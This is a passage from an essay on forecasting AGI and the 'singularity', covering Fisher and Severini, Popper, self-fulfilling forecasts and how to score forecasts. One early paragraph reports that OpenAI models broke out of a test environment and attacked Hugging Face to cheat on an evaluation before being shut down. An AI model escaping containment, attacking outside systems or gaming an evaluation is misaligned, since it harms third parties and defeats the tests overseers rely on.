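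A transformation might not need an intelligent machine. Vinge thought biologists might improve the human mind, or people might become superhumanly intelligent through close links with computers. Bostrom also considered biological routes to superintelligence, but expected them to be more limited because transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons.

It is still difficult to recognise when a technology has arrived if people have not agreed on how to define it. Müller and Bostrom later realised that "most human professions" could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. The word "singularity" is more ambiguous, with at least nine overlapping meanings.

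Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman said in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". A few days earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at a research firm, disagreed with Altman, saying that a singularity would require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them and OpenAI was able to shut them down. The dispute is mainly about what "singularity" means, so a definition fixed beforehand could have settled it.

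### How far ahead to look

Fisher and Severini next ask what time frame suits predictions about technology. Most historians and social scientists study much shorter periods than Kurzweil and Modis do, and use different concepts. Fisher and Severini compare the study of very long trends to a science that has not yet agreed on its basic methods, so arguments like the one between Kurzweil and Modis never get resolved. They partly blame universities for ignoring the subject and leaving amateurs and technologists to invent their own methods.

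This is a fair description of cosmic history, but forecasts about AI don't depend on cosmic history. If Kurzweil had left out everything before 1900, his argument about computers would be no weaker. METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete begins in 2019. Researchers can also measure how far ahead forecasts remain useful by scoring old forecasts made over different horizons. Acemoglu's limit of ten years may be sensible for economic productivity, but it needs the same kind of evidence as a forecast for 2045.

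### Three futures

The remaining question is whether technological progress will speed up, hold steady or stall. Fisher and Severini answer with a simple model that compares the growth of bottlenecks, B, with the growth of innovations, I. A bottleneck is a problem that holds back further progress until someone solves it. As technology advances, both the bottlenecks and the innovations that would break them take more technology to recognise or create. The model has three possible outcomes:

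- Stagnation (B > I): bottlenecks multiply faster than people can solve them, so each innovation takes more time and effort than the last.
- Steady state (B = I): new ideas keep pace with new bottlenecks, and progress continues at a roughly constant rate.
- Singularity (B < I): each innovation makes the next one easier, so progress accelerates.

Kurzweil expects the singularity, while the falling productivity of research points towards stagnation. Fisher and Severini do not treat the three as permanent, so a period of rapid growth could give way to a slow one. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) gives governments a reason to care which comes next. It compares a "normal" path for AI, where regulation can gradually take hold as it did with electricity, with a singularity that could quickly make familiar laws obsolete.

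The model helps sort opinions, but nobody can yet use it to make a forecast, because it has no units for bottlenecks or innovations. It also doesn't show that AGI requires accelerating progress. Under the model's assumptions, a new bottleneck doesn't lower the level of technology already reached, so that level keeps rising in all three futures as long as any innovation continues. As with the growth curves, the outcome depends on whether the level passes the threshold for AGI.

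Suppose technology now stands at 100 on some scale and will gain 10 points over the next decade. After that, the gain per decade doubles in the singularity, stays the same in the steady state, and halves in stagnation. The table shows how long technology takes to reach a near and a distant threshold in each future.

| Future | Time to reach 115 | Time to reach 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | About 13 years | About 34 years |
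| Steady state | 15 years | 100 years |
| Stagnation | 20 years | Never, because the level stays below 120 |

Which of the three futures occurs changes the date of AGI by only a few years if AGI requires little further progress, but if it requires much more, the difference determines whether AGI arrives this century or at all. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much progress remains as well as the shape of the curve, and the study covers only the shape. Acceleration matters more for the claim that AI will go on to change society beyond recognition than for the claim that AGI will arrive.

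### Doubts that later results have overtaken

Several of the study's reasons for doubt date from before 2025. One is that AI learns by copying people and so cannot do better than they do. Another is "model collapse", in which AI systems trained on the output of other AI systems get steadily worse. Fisher and Severini also mention doubts about whether AI can reason.

AI has since exceeded human performance at work that requires judgement. Suleyman reported in November 2025 that Microsoft's diagnostic system had solved 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as challenges, while doctors solved about 20% at most. He also thought AI had effectively passed the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in conversation that it is human. Even the enthusiasts at a 2009 conference on AGI had given this a 50% chance of happening by 2040.

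Model collapse does occur when developers repeatedly train systems on unfiltered model output, but it has not stopped progress. Developers now train reasoning models partly on the models' own attempts at problems, rewarding the attempts that reach a correct answer. A system trained this way can learn methods that no person has shown it.

Acemoglu's narrower version of the first doubt holds up better, because he was writing about tasks for which there is no good information about the right outcome, whereas a published medical case has a known answer. The economic objections are also still open. ITIF's *AI is much more evolutionary than revolutionary* (2025) argues that it will be hard for AI even to match the internet's effect on society between 1995 and 2020. Someone can doubt that AI will have a large social effect and still accept that AGI is coming.

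### The burden of argument

Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists, who believe that AGI is approaching, have a great deal to prove. Transformationalists must show that machine intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. A strong transformationalist must be completely sure of all three, which Fisher and Severini consider closer to faith than to science. They consider the weaker, probabilistic version of the view difficult but not impossible to defend.

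The strong form carries a heavy burden of proof, but the weak form carries a lighter one than Fisher and Severini suggest. If someone gives each of the three claims an independent 80% chance, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that all three are true is 51%. If arrival requires only the first two, because slower growth can also reach the threshold, the chance is 64%. A person can therefore have serious doubts about every step and still think AGI more likely than not, but cannot conclude that it is inevitable.

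Fisher and Severini also write that these questions "may never be fully answerable". That is probably true of the question of what intelligence is. But a working system would settle whether a machine can do most human jobs, and economists can measure whether research is speeding up. Altman and Pachocki have even given a date for one part of this, saying OpenAI expects that AI may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028.

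Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was and raced to be first. If they are right, AGI is not inevitable now, because people could stop believing that it is. The events of 2026 suggest that this belief leads to racing less reliably than they feared. Altman believes that the singularity has begun, but he still wants the world to be able to slow down.

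Finally, Fisher and Severini recommend bringing more kinds of experts into the debate, especially philosophers of history, science and technology, epistemologists and political theorists. Their study is a good argument for this, because a computer scientist's training does not help much in judging whether a past trend will continue. But they offer no evidence that philosophers or political theorists predict technology any better than engineers do. To find out, someone would have to score the forecasts of both groups.

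## Two limits on prediction: unknown discoveries and forecasts that change the outcome

Two old arguments suggest that long-range forecasts of technology can't work. According to the first, new technology depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, so nobody can foresee it. According to the second, people react to a forecast once they hear it, and their reactions change what happens.

### Popper's argument

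The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version of the argument from unknown discoveries in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" he meant the belief that history follows laws or patterns from which people can predict its course, as Karl Marx predicted the end of capitalism. Popper summarised his case in five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, explains one by one:

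1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about producing food.

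The argument depends most on step 2. Popper supported it by arguing that we can't know today what we shall only know tomorrow. Anyone who predicted a new theory in full would have to state it, and people would then already have it. Popper also offered a formal proof that no predictor, whether a scientist or a computer, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people don't know yet, nobody can know it now, but the definition doesn't show that any such knowledge is coming. The objection is logically correct but makes little practical difference because, as the essay concedes, people have kept learning things nobody expected.

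The essay's other objection, that step 3 is too sweeping, is more damaging. Discoveries can strongly influence history without influencing every part of it, so somebody may know a few of the important developments of the next 30 years even if nobody can know them all. For example, everyone who will be over 65 in 2056 is already over 30, so demographers can estimate the number of old people without knowing what scientists will discover.

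Popper accepted that economists can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He aimed his argument at prophecies that one age must give way to another. The forecast "AGI will probably arrive by 2045 if investment keeps growing" is closer to the conditional predictions he accepted than "AGI is bound to arrive", which resembles the prophecies he rejected.

Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, applies Popper's criticism to Kurzweil and other believers in a singularity. Perone objects only to presenting their predictions as science. That is a fair complaint about a supposed law of accelerating returns, but not about a forecaster who gives AGI a 40% chance and calls the number a judgement.

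### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre sharpened step 2 in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credited to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that consists of a radically new concept, because describing the concept is part of making the prediction.

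He thought people could still predict some inventions, such as flying machines, because they already knew about birds and machines and had only to combine the two ideas. In *Tempering predictions of progress*, Ballor makes the same allowance for Bill Gates's forecast that speech recognition, touch screens, and tablets that read handwriting would change how people use computers, since none of these was a radically new concept.

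The argument therefore covers fewer technologies than it first seems to, though a forecaster often can't tell which ones. For example, nobody has shown whether AGI needs a radically new idea or only more work on existing ideas.

MacIntyre's example also concerns only the idea of the wheel. After describing the wheel, the forecaster could still predict that somebody would build a working one within ten years, or that most villages would have one within a hundred. Forecasts of arrival are usually about working examples, wide use or social effects, which can come long after the idea.

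MacIntyre also argued from mathematical logic. In 1936 Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula of arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre inferred that no computer program could ever predict even some of the theorems mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. But Church ruled out only a procedure that works for every formula, so a program could still work for some of them. A mathematician can also, without having a proof, reasonably give a conjecture a 70% chance of being proved within ten years.

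### Naming a function and naming a mechanism

The main reply to Popper and MacIntyre is that one can predict what a technology will do without knowing how it will do it. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, sees no inherent difficulty in predicting that someone will make a certain discovery, although he thinks we cannot know its content until it is made. He connects this with a general trade-off: the more detailed a claim is, the less secure it is. For example, someone may estimate that a tree is 25 feet tall, be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and be completely certain that it is between an inch and 100 yards.

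The English engineer George Cayley's forecast of powered flight is a good example of one that named a function. In 1809 he wrote that people would soon travel by air more safely than by sea, at up to 100 miles per hour. He knew that this required an engine much lighter for its power than any in existence, but he did not know what kind of engine it would be. He was right about the function, but powered flight took about a century to arrive.

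*The Future Is Ours*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a 1949 *Popular Mechanics* forecast that future computers might have only 1,000 vacuum tubes and weigh only 1.5 tons. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, had 18,000 tubes and weighed 30 tons. The magazine was right that computers would shrink, but its forecast still relied on tubes, which transistors replaced within about a decade.

MacIntyre's argument doesn't excuse this mistake, because Bell Laboratories had already announced the transistor in 1948. A forecaster who names a mechanism can choose the wrong existing idea as well as fail to foresee a new one. Kurzweil took the same risk when he predicted that the software for human-level AI would come from detailed brain scans.

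The reply applies only when somebody has already thought of the function, and many discoveries answer questions nobody had asked. Rescher's example is Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak culture of cholera. They recovered, and they stayed healthy when he later gave them a dose strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken. The accident led him to a new way of making vaccines.

Naming a function also doesn't show that anything can perform it. People have described perpetual motion machines in detail for centuries, but none can exist. Cayley had better grounds for confidence because birds show that something heavier than air can fly. Forecasts of AGI have similar support, since human brains already do what AGI is supposed to do. But brains don't show that engineers will find a way to copy the ability, just as birds didn't show that anyone would build a light enough engine.

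Finally, correctly predicting what a technology will do does not show when it will arrive. Cayley expected flight too early. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that man would not fly for 50 years, but the brothers flew two years later. Wilbur was one of the two people closest to success and was still wrong by 48 years, so knowing a technology well does not guarantee an accurate forecast of its date.

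### Probabilities without blueprints

Popper and MacIntyre rule out describing a new idea in detail before anyone has had it, but not estimating the probability that the idea, or a machine that depends on it, will arrive. A patent office can estimate how many patents it will grant next year without knowing what any of them will describe. Ballor likewise says that radical innovations are statistically likely although nobody can know what they will be.

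Suppose that researchers in some field have each year solved about 5% of its remaining major problems. A forecaster who knows nothing else about one of these problems could give it a chance of

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

of being solved within 20 years. The estimate requires no knowledge of the solution. It does assume that the problem is typical of the others and that people will keep working at the same rate, and both assumptions are doubtful for a technology unlike any before it.

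Forecasters often foresaw what a technology would do, but rarely its mechanism, date or social effects. City Journal goes too far in stating that nobody predicted the railway, the aircraft, the telephone, television or the internet. Cayley predicted the aircraft, and Mises Wire notes that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set.

The argument from unknown discoveries is a stronger objection to claims that a technology is bound to arrive than to estimates of its probability. If the technology depends on an idea nobody has had, the idea might not exist or nobody might find it, and only a probability can allow for that.

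### Forecasts that make themselves true

Marx's forecast faced another difficulty because it was public. McDonough points out that capitalists could read about the faults of capitalism and correct them before the workers revolted. It is hard to establish how far this happened, but it could happen with any public forecast about people. Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts. In the Greek legend, a prophecy that Oedipus will kill his father leads his parents to abandon him, and he later kills his father without recognising him.

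Robert Merton, the sociologist who collected cases of multiple invention, introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay to describe a false belief that makes people act in ways that make it come true. His main example was a sound bank that fails because a rumour of its insolvency causes all the depositors to demand their money at once. The term "self-fulfilling forecast" is slightly broader and covers any forecast whose publication helps bring about what it predicts, even if the event might have happened anyway.

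A public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. A forecaster who allows for the reaction by publishing a different number must then allow for the reaction to that number, and some economists concluded that these adjustments would never end. Grunberg and Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that they can end, and Herbert Simon reached a similar result in the same year.

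The result can be shown for a single probability. Let p be the published chance that a technology will arrive by some date, and let f(p) be the actual chance once people have reacted to the forecast. The forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p. Suppose that f is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the actual chance jump. If the forecast is 0, the actual chance can't be lower, and if the forecast is 1, the actual chance can't be higher. The two must therefore be equal for at least one forecast from 0 to 1, inclusive.

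For example, suppose that optimism attracts investment and that the chance of arrival is 0.2 plus 0.7 times the published probability. A self-consistent forecast must satisfy

p = 0.2 + 0.7p

so 0.3p = 0.2, and p = 2/3. A forecaster who publishes 50% raises the actual chance only to 55%, and one who publishes 90% raises it to 83%. Only a forecast of two thirds is correct once people have reacted to it. Yet the chance would be just 20% if everyone were sure that the technology would not arrive, so most of the 67% comes from belief in the forecast.

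The proof fails if the response jumps. Suppose a government will ban the technology if the published chance exceeds 50%, and the chance of arrival is 10% with the ban and 80% without it. Any forecast up to 50% is then too low, and any forecast above 50% is too high. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may also not exist in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

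Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proposes getting around such jumps by choosing the forecast partly at random. In the example of the ban, a forecaster could publish 50% four times in seven and 51% otherwise. The technology would then arrive in about half of all cases, which matches the average forecast. But the forecasts would be almost useless, since the actual chance would be 80% after a forecast of 50% and 10% after one of 51%.

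Perdomo also shows that a forecaster who doesn't know how forecasts change the outcome can learn this by publishing many of them and observing what happens. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many forecasts. This could work for predicting which patients will develop heart disease. It is little help in predicting the arrival of AGI, which will happen at most once, years after the forecast.

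### When several forecasts could be correct

Some responses have more than one self-consistent forecast. Suppose investors ignore a technology if its published chance of arrival is 30% or less, and spend all they can if it is 70% or more. Between these levels, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds two points to the actual chance. A graph of the actual chance against the forecast is roughly S-shaped.

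| Published chance | Actual chance after people react |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% |

Forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% would each match the actual chance once published, but the 50% forecast is unstable. If a forecaster publishes 45%, the actual chance becomes 40%. Updating the forecast to 40% lowers the chance to 30%, and another update lowers it to 10%, where it stays. Starting from 55%, the same process leads to 90%. Two forecasters with the same evidence could therefore publish 10% and 90%, and each would be right if the public believed that forecast and ignored the other.

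Forecasts of 50% would also be correct on average, but they wouldn't help anyone distinguish cases where the technology arrives from cases where it doesn't. Perdomo proves more generally that forecasts can match outcomes perfectly on average and still explain none of the variation in them. A forecaster who wanted a better record could publish 90% instead and help make the technology arrive.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the response curve for a major technology. But Fisher and Severini suggest that belief in AGI could make competitors race to build it, which would mean the curve rises, perhaps steeply.

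### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law is the standard example of a technological forecast that helped make itself true. ASML's *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law* reports that Gordon Moore later called his 1965 prediction "a wild extrapolation", and describes the law as a highly ambitious target the industry set for itself. According to Bits&Chips, Moore agreed that such a trend becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" once it is established. His colleague Carver Mead said the law was really about people's belief in the future and their willingness to put energy into bringing it about.

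Mollick (2006) describes how companies used Moore's law to predict what chips would be able to do, and then made those predictions their production goals. When they met the goals, the law looked more reliable, which gave everyone more reason to plan by it.

Planning by the same law also helped companies coordinate. A new generation of chips needs new materials, machines and design software from different firms. No firm wants to finish years before the others, and one that finishes late loses sales. In the early 1990s the American industry began to publish a shared roadmap of what each generation would require and when, which later became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. According to HPCwire, even the final edition predicted that Moore's law would continue for some time, although it also predicted that shrinking transistors would reach an economic limit in 2021.

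A published target can't overcome physical limits, however. The 2001 roadmap projected that processors would run at over 10 gigahertz by 2010, but most still ran at less than 4 because faster chips overheated. In a more extreme example from City Journal, car engines that followed Moore's law would shrink to the size of an ant and become a thousand times more powerful, which no amount of money or belief could achieve.

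The evidence from Moore, Mead and the roadmaps shows that the forecast influenced what companies did, but not how much slower progress would have been without it. Chipmakers had strong commercial reasons to improve their products anyway, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Moore's law.

### Promises that become requirements

Scholars in the Netherlands and elsewhere have studied similar effects in many technologies, a field now known as the sociology of expectations. One of its founders, Harro van Lente, described in his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, how a promise can turn into an obligation. Researchers say that a technology could solve an important problem. If governments or companies accept this and provide money and time, the researchers must then try to deliver what they promised. Competitors who doubted the promise may join in as well, because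 they don't want to risk being left behind if it proves true.

A forecast that a technology is inevitable can attract effort even from people who privately think the forecast exaggerated, as long as they expect other participants to act as if the technology will arrive.

But many confident promises fail, as AT&T's did with the Picturephone. City Journal quotes a forecast, published in a 1974 book, that the internal combustion engine would be "a thing of the past" by the end of the century. Case studies like van Lente's can show how a promise attracted money and people, but not how often promises come true because people believed them.

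### Warnings that prove false

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, which is often the purpose of a warning. Merton called such a forecast a "suicidal prophecy". Communications of the ACM compares it to a parent's warning to a child to get out of the road or be hit by a car. If the child moves, the prediction turns out false, but the parent was right to make it.

The effect can make a good forecaster look bad. Suppose that a disaster has an 80% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and that each percentage point in the published forecast lowers the chance by 0.6 points because people take precautions:

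f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

If an expert publishes the 80%, precautions reduce the actual chance to 32%. Over many such warnings, the expert will seem to exaggerate badly. The self-consistent forecast is 50%, but publishing it would hide how dangerous doing nothing would be and lead to fewer precautions.

The year 2000 (Y2K) computer problem is the usual example of a forecast that changes the outcome. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Experts warned of failures in banking, power and transport. Organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Communications of the ACM credits the warnings with leading to appropriate action. Sceptics reply that countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less and also had few serious failures. That comparison is some evidence that the warnings were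 exaggerated, but those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that companies had repaired elsewhere.

A predicted disaster may also fail to happen because of an unexpected discovery, as in Malthus's case, or because the warning was wrong. Its absence therefore doesn't show that the warning worked or that it was mistaken. People who issue warnings can make the outcome less ambiguous by saying in advance what they expect if nobody acts and which actions would reduce the danger. If nobody takes those actions and the disaster still doesn't happen, that is evidence against the warning.

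Forecasts of arrival have the opposite problem. In the S-shaped example, a technology may arrive after a forecast of 90%, though it would have had only a 10% chance if the public had believed a pessimist. A good forecast therefore doesn't show that the technology was inevitable. This matters most when forecasters can act on their own predictions. OpenAI's statement that AI may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028 is partly a plan. If it comes true, that will show that the company could carry out its plan, not that nobody could have stopped it.

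A forecaster could avoid influencing the outcome by sealing a forecast until the predicted date had passed. That would give a cleaner test of the forecaster's knowledge, but nobody could use the forecast in the meantime, and other people's public forecasts would still affect what happened.

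## What makes a forecast of arrival testable

Sealing a forecast is useful only if the forecast can turn out wrong. Waiting can never refute the forecast that a technology will arrive some day, because it could still arrive later. A single working example would refute the forecast that it will never arrive, but no amount of waiting can prove it. If the forecast is that it will arrive by the end of 2040, everyone will know by 1 January 2041 whether it was right, as long as they agree on what counts as arrival.

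### What years of waiting show

Waiting does provide evidence about an undated claim once somebody attaches a rate to it. Suppose a believer thinks that a technology has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, and a doubter thinks it will never arrive. If the doubter is right, thirty years without arrival are certain. If the believer is right, their chance is 0.97^30, or 40%. Thirty such years therefore favour the doubter by 1 to 0.40, or about 2.5 to 1. In general, n years without arrival favour "never" over a yearly chance r by

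1 / (1 − r)^n

The last column of the table shows how confident a person should be in "never" after thirty years if they started out undecided between "never" and the stated rate.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Chance of 30 years without it | Odds in favour of "never" | Chance of "never", up from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 1.03 to 1 | 51% |
| 1% | 74% | 1.4 to 1 | 57% |
| 3% | 40% | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
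| 10% | 4% | 24 to 1 | 96% |

If the technology still hasn't arrived, that is strong evidence against forecasts that it would come soon, but hardly any against forecasts that it would take centuries. Someone who believes it will arrive but never states a rate of arrival can therefore always claim to have meant a low one.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson applied this reasoning to AGI by treating each year since AI research began in 1956 as a failed trial. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule puts the chance of success after n failures at 1/(n + 2), which gives 50% in the first year. Davidson thought this far too high for AGI. His central choice for the first year was 1 in 300, which becomes 1/(300 + n) after n failures. The 64 failures up to 2020 lower it only to 1 in 364. On the same assumptions, someone who initially saw a 10% chance that AGI was impossible should have raised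 that to just 12% by 2020.

The result depends on which years count as trials. Years when nobody was trying to build the technology, or when no computer was powerful enough, provide little evidence about whether it is feasible. Davidson also considered starting the count in 2000, which removes most of the evidence from years without success.

### Dates that move

In a letter to Physics Today, a plasma physicist recalled 60 years of promises about nuclear fusion. A reactor was said to be 10 years away when the research programs were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and 30 years away when they were 30.

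Changing a forecast is reasonable when people learn something new, and the original can still be tested if it stays on record and any miss is counted. If someone has predicted a technology "within 30 years" every year since 1970 and it still hasn't arrived, the latest forecast is always open, so checking only that one will never reveal an error. Checking all of them shows that the 1970 forecast failed in 2000, the 1971 forecast failed in 2001, and so on.

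Old forecasts also show how fast the expected date is moving. Takeda (2023) reviewed published estimates for fusion and found that the expected wait for a demonstration plant was longest in 2006, at 29.2 years. Takeda later told Gizmodo that scientists' estimates of the wait for fusion had fallen from 28.3 years to 17.8 years over two decades. The wait shrank by 10.5 years while 20 years passed, so the expected date slipped by about half a year per year.

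A receding date doesn't show that a technology will never come. According to the same letter in Physics Today, people used to make the 30-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

### How to score a probability

A forecast that gives an event a 70% chance isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen, since that should occur three times in ten. Graders therefore have to look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events given a 20% chance about 20% of the time, and so on. Checking this takes a lot of forecasts, because even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, anywhere from 10 to 18 out of 20 independent events given a 70% chance could easily happen.

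Calibration isn't enough by itself. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

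Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes that the chance is q but states p, the score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and the term before it is smallest when p equals q. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, a forecaster who believed the chance was 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 30% but only 0.30 for stating zero.

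Forecasts of arrival are also hard to score if the technology has not arrived by the time of grading. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) merge all the probability that a forecast gives to dates after grading into one outcome, "not yet", and then apply a proper score.

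Suppose that in 2000 two forecasters, Ana and Ben, each gave the chance that a technology would arrive by the end of 2010, 2020 and 2030. It arrived in 2025. The table gives their Brier scores for each date.

| By the end of | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast | Arrived? | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30% | 5% | No | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| 2020 | 60% | 15% | No | 0.36 | 0.0225 |
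| 2030 | 80% | 30% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Total | | | | 0.49 | 0.515 |

At the end of 2020, Ben was far ahead, with a score of 0.025 against Ana's 0.45. When the technology arrived five years later, Ana moved slightly ahead. If it had still not arrived by the end of 2030, Ana would have finished with 1.09 and Ben with 0.115. A single technology therefore gives little evidence about which of them is the better forecaster.

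The logarithmic score, another proper rule, uses only the probability that each forecaster gave to what happened. In 2020 the technology had not yet arrived. Ben had given that outcome 85% and Ana 40%, so the evidence favoured Ben by about 2 to 1. This is the waiting-time calculation again, with Ana in the believer's place. After the arrival, the score uses the probability that each had given to the 2020s. Ana had given it 20% and Ben 15%, so the evidence then favoured Ana by 4 to 3.

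Leaving technologies that have not arrived out of the scoring would favour people who expect everything soon. Graders also should not use the forecast they are scoring to fill in the missing dates. In simulations where Jonkers and colleagues knew the correct forecast, such rules sometimes ranked a worse one above it. Even a proper score does not assess what a forecast says about the years after the cut-off. Two people who agree about every year up to 2030 must get the same score in 2030, even if one expects the technology by 2050 and the other expects it never to come.

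### Seven obstacles in old forecasts

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser tried to learn from past forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts. He found seven obstacles and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from these forecasts. A study he commissioned, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), ran into many of the same problems.

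The most basic obstacle is vague wording. One 1972 forecast, that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, is specific enough to check. The State of Hawaii's *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Measurements at Mauna Loa* give an average of 369.55 for 2000, and the yearly average first passed 380 in 2006, so the forecast was wrong. A 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The forecasters didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast must be, so anyone grading their prediction has to decide. Another 1964 forecast was that the military would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka, which seems to fit, had been in use since 1942, so Mullins's researchers suspected that they were misreading the forecast.

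Even a precise forecast is hard to grade if the records are missing or its subject no longer exists. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000. Other forecasts were about the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia, which had ceased to exist by the forecast dates.

Few of the old forecasters stated how confident they were. If half of a person's forecasts come true, that is a good result if they gave each a 50% chance but a bad one if they gave each 90%. Many forecasters used words such as "likely", which different people take to mean very different probabilities, so Mullins had to convert the words by rule. Mullins didn't count statements with "may" or "could" as forecasts, and treated "likely", "probably" and "will" all as forecasts that the event would happen, so a cautious forecaster could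 receive the same grade as a certain one.

A high success rate also means little without a baseline, because the questions may have been easy. Muehlhauser's example is a forecast that world population will be larger than five billion in ten years. A grader could compare forecasts with a simple extension of the trend, or with a poll of educated people at the time, but such comparisons are rarely available for old forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided the problem in a long study of political experts by giving each question a fixed set of answers. If a country's borders could stay the same, expand or contract, random guessing would be right a third of the time, and Tetlock could check whether the experts did better.

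Forecasters may also have had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies later checked the forecasts. Some studies that did plan a check used improper scoring rules, so forecasters could sometimes expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs.

It is also difficult to find out why some forecasts did better than others. Mullins compared forecasting methods, but nearly all the forecasts by expert judgement came from a single report the RAND Corporation published in 1964. If those forecasts did worse than forecasts from trends, the reason could be the method, the experts or the questions in that report. To separate these, a researcher would have to assign methods to forecasters at random and give everyone the same questions.

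Finally, a good study may concern a different kind of forecast from the one being judged. For instance, Tetlock asked whether a country's governing party would keep its majority two elections later. Control of a legislature changes often, whereas some of Open Philanthropy's grants relied on stable trends and others on events that had never happened before. Many of Muehlhauser's colleagues had also practised calibration, which probably few of Tetlock's experts had done. Nearly every study of forecasting presents the same difficulty to someone deciding whether to believe a forecast of AGI.

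### The 30% window

Graders also have to decide how close a predicted date must be to the actual one. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A 1990 forecast for 2000 has a horizon of ten years, so it succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes an earlier study of technology forecasts that used the same rule.

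For a 30-year forecast, 30% of the horizon is nine years. A window of nine years on either side spans 18 years, or 19 calendar years counting the predicted year. The window widens with the horizon because a three-year error matters more in a five-year forecast than in a 30-year one. But the choice of 30% is arbitrary, and Mullins calls it "subjectively-derived".

The rule can be too generous, as it was with the carbon dioxide forecast. That forecast had a horizon of 28 years, so the window extended about eight years either side of 2000. The concentration passed 380 parts per million in 2006, so the forecast counts as a success even though it was false as stated. The rule can also be too strict. Mullins read "by 2000" as "in about 2000", so a forecast counted as a failure if the technology arrived very early, even though the forecast was literally true.

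Wider windows are easier to hit by luck. Mullins estimated how often a random guess would succeed if the event were equally likely in any of 59 years. A 10-year forecast has a window of seven calendar years, so the chance is 7/59, or 12%. For a 30-year forecast it is 19/59, or 32%. If forecasts at both horizons succeeded 35% of the time, the 10-year forecasters would have shown much more skill. Muehlhauser did not find this baseline convincing, and it is crude, since real forecasters know that some dates are more plausible than others. But without some correction for luck, the rule favours long horizons.

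### Remembered forecasts and shared assumptions

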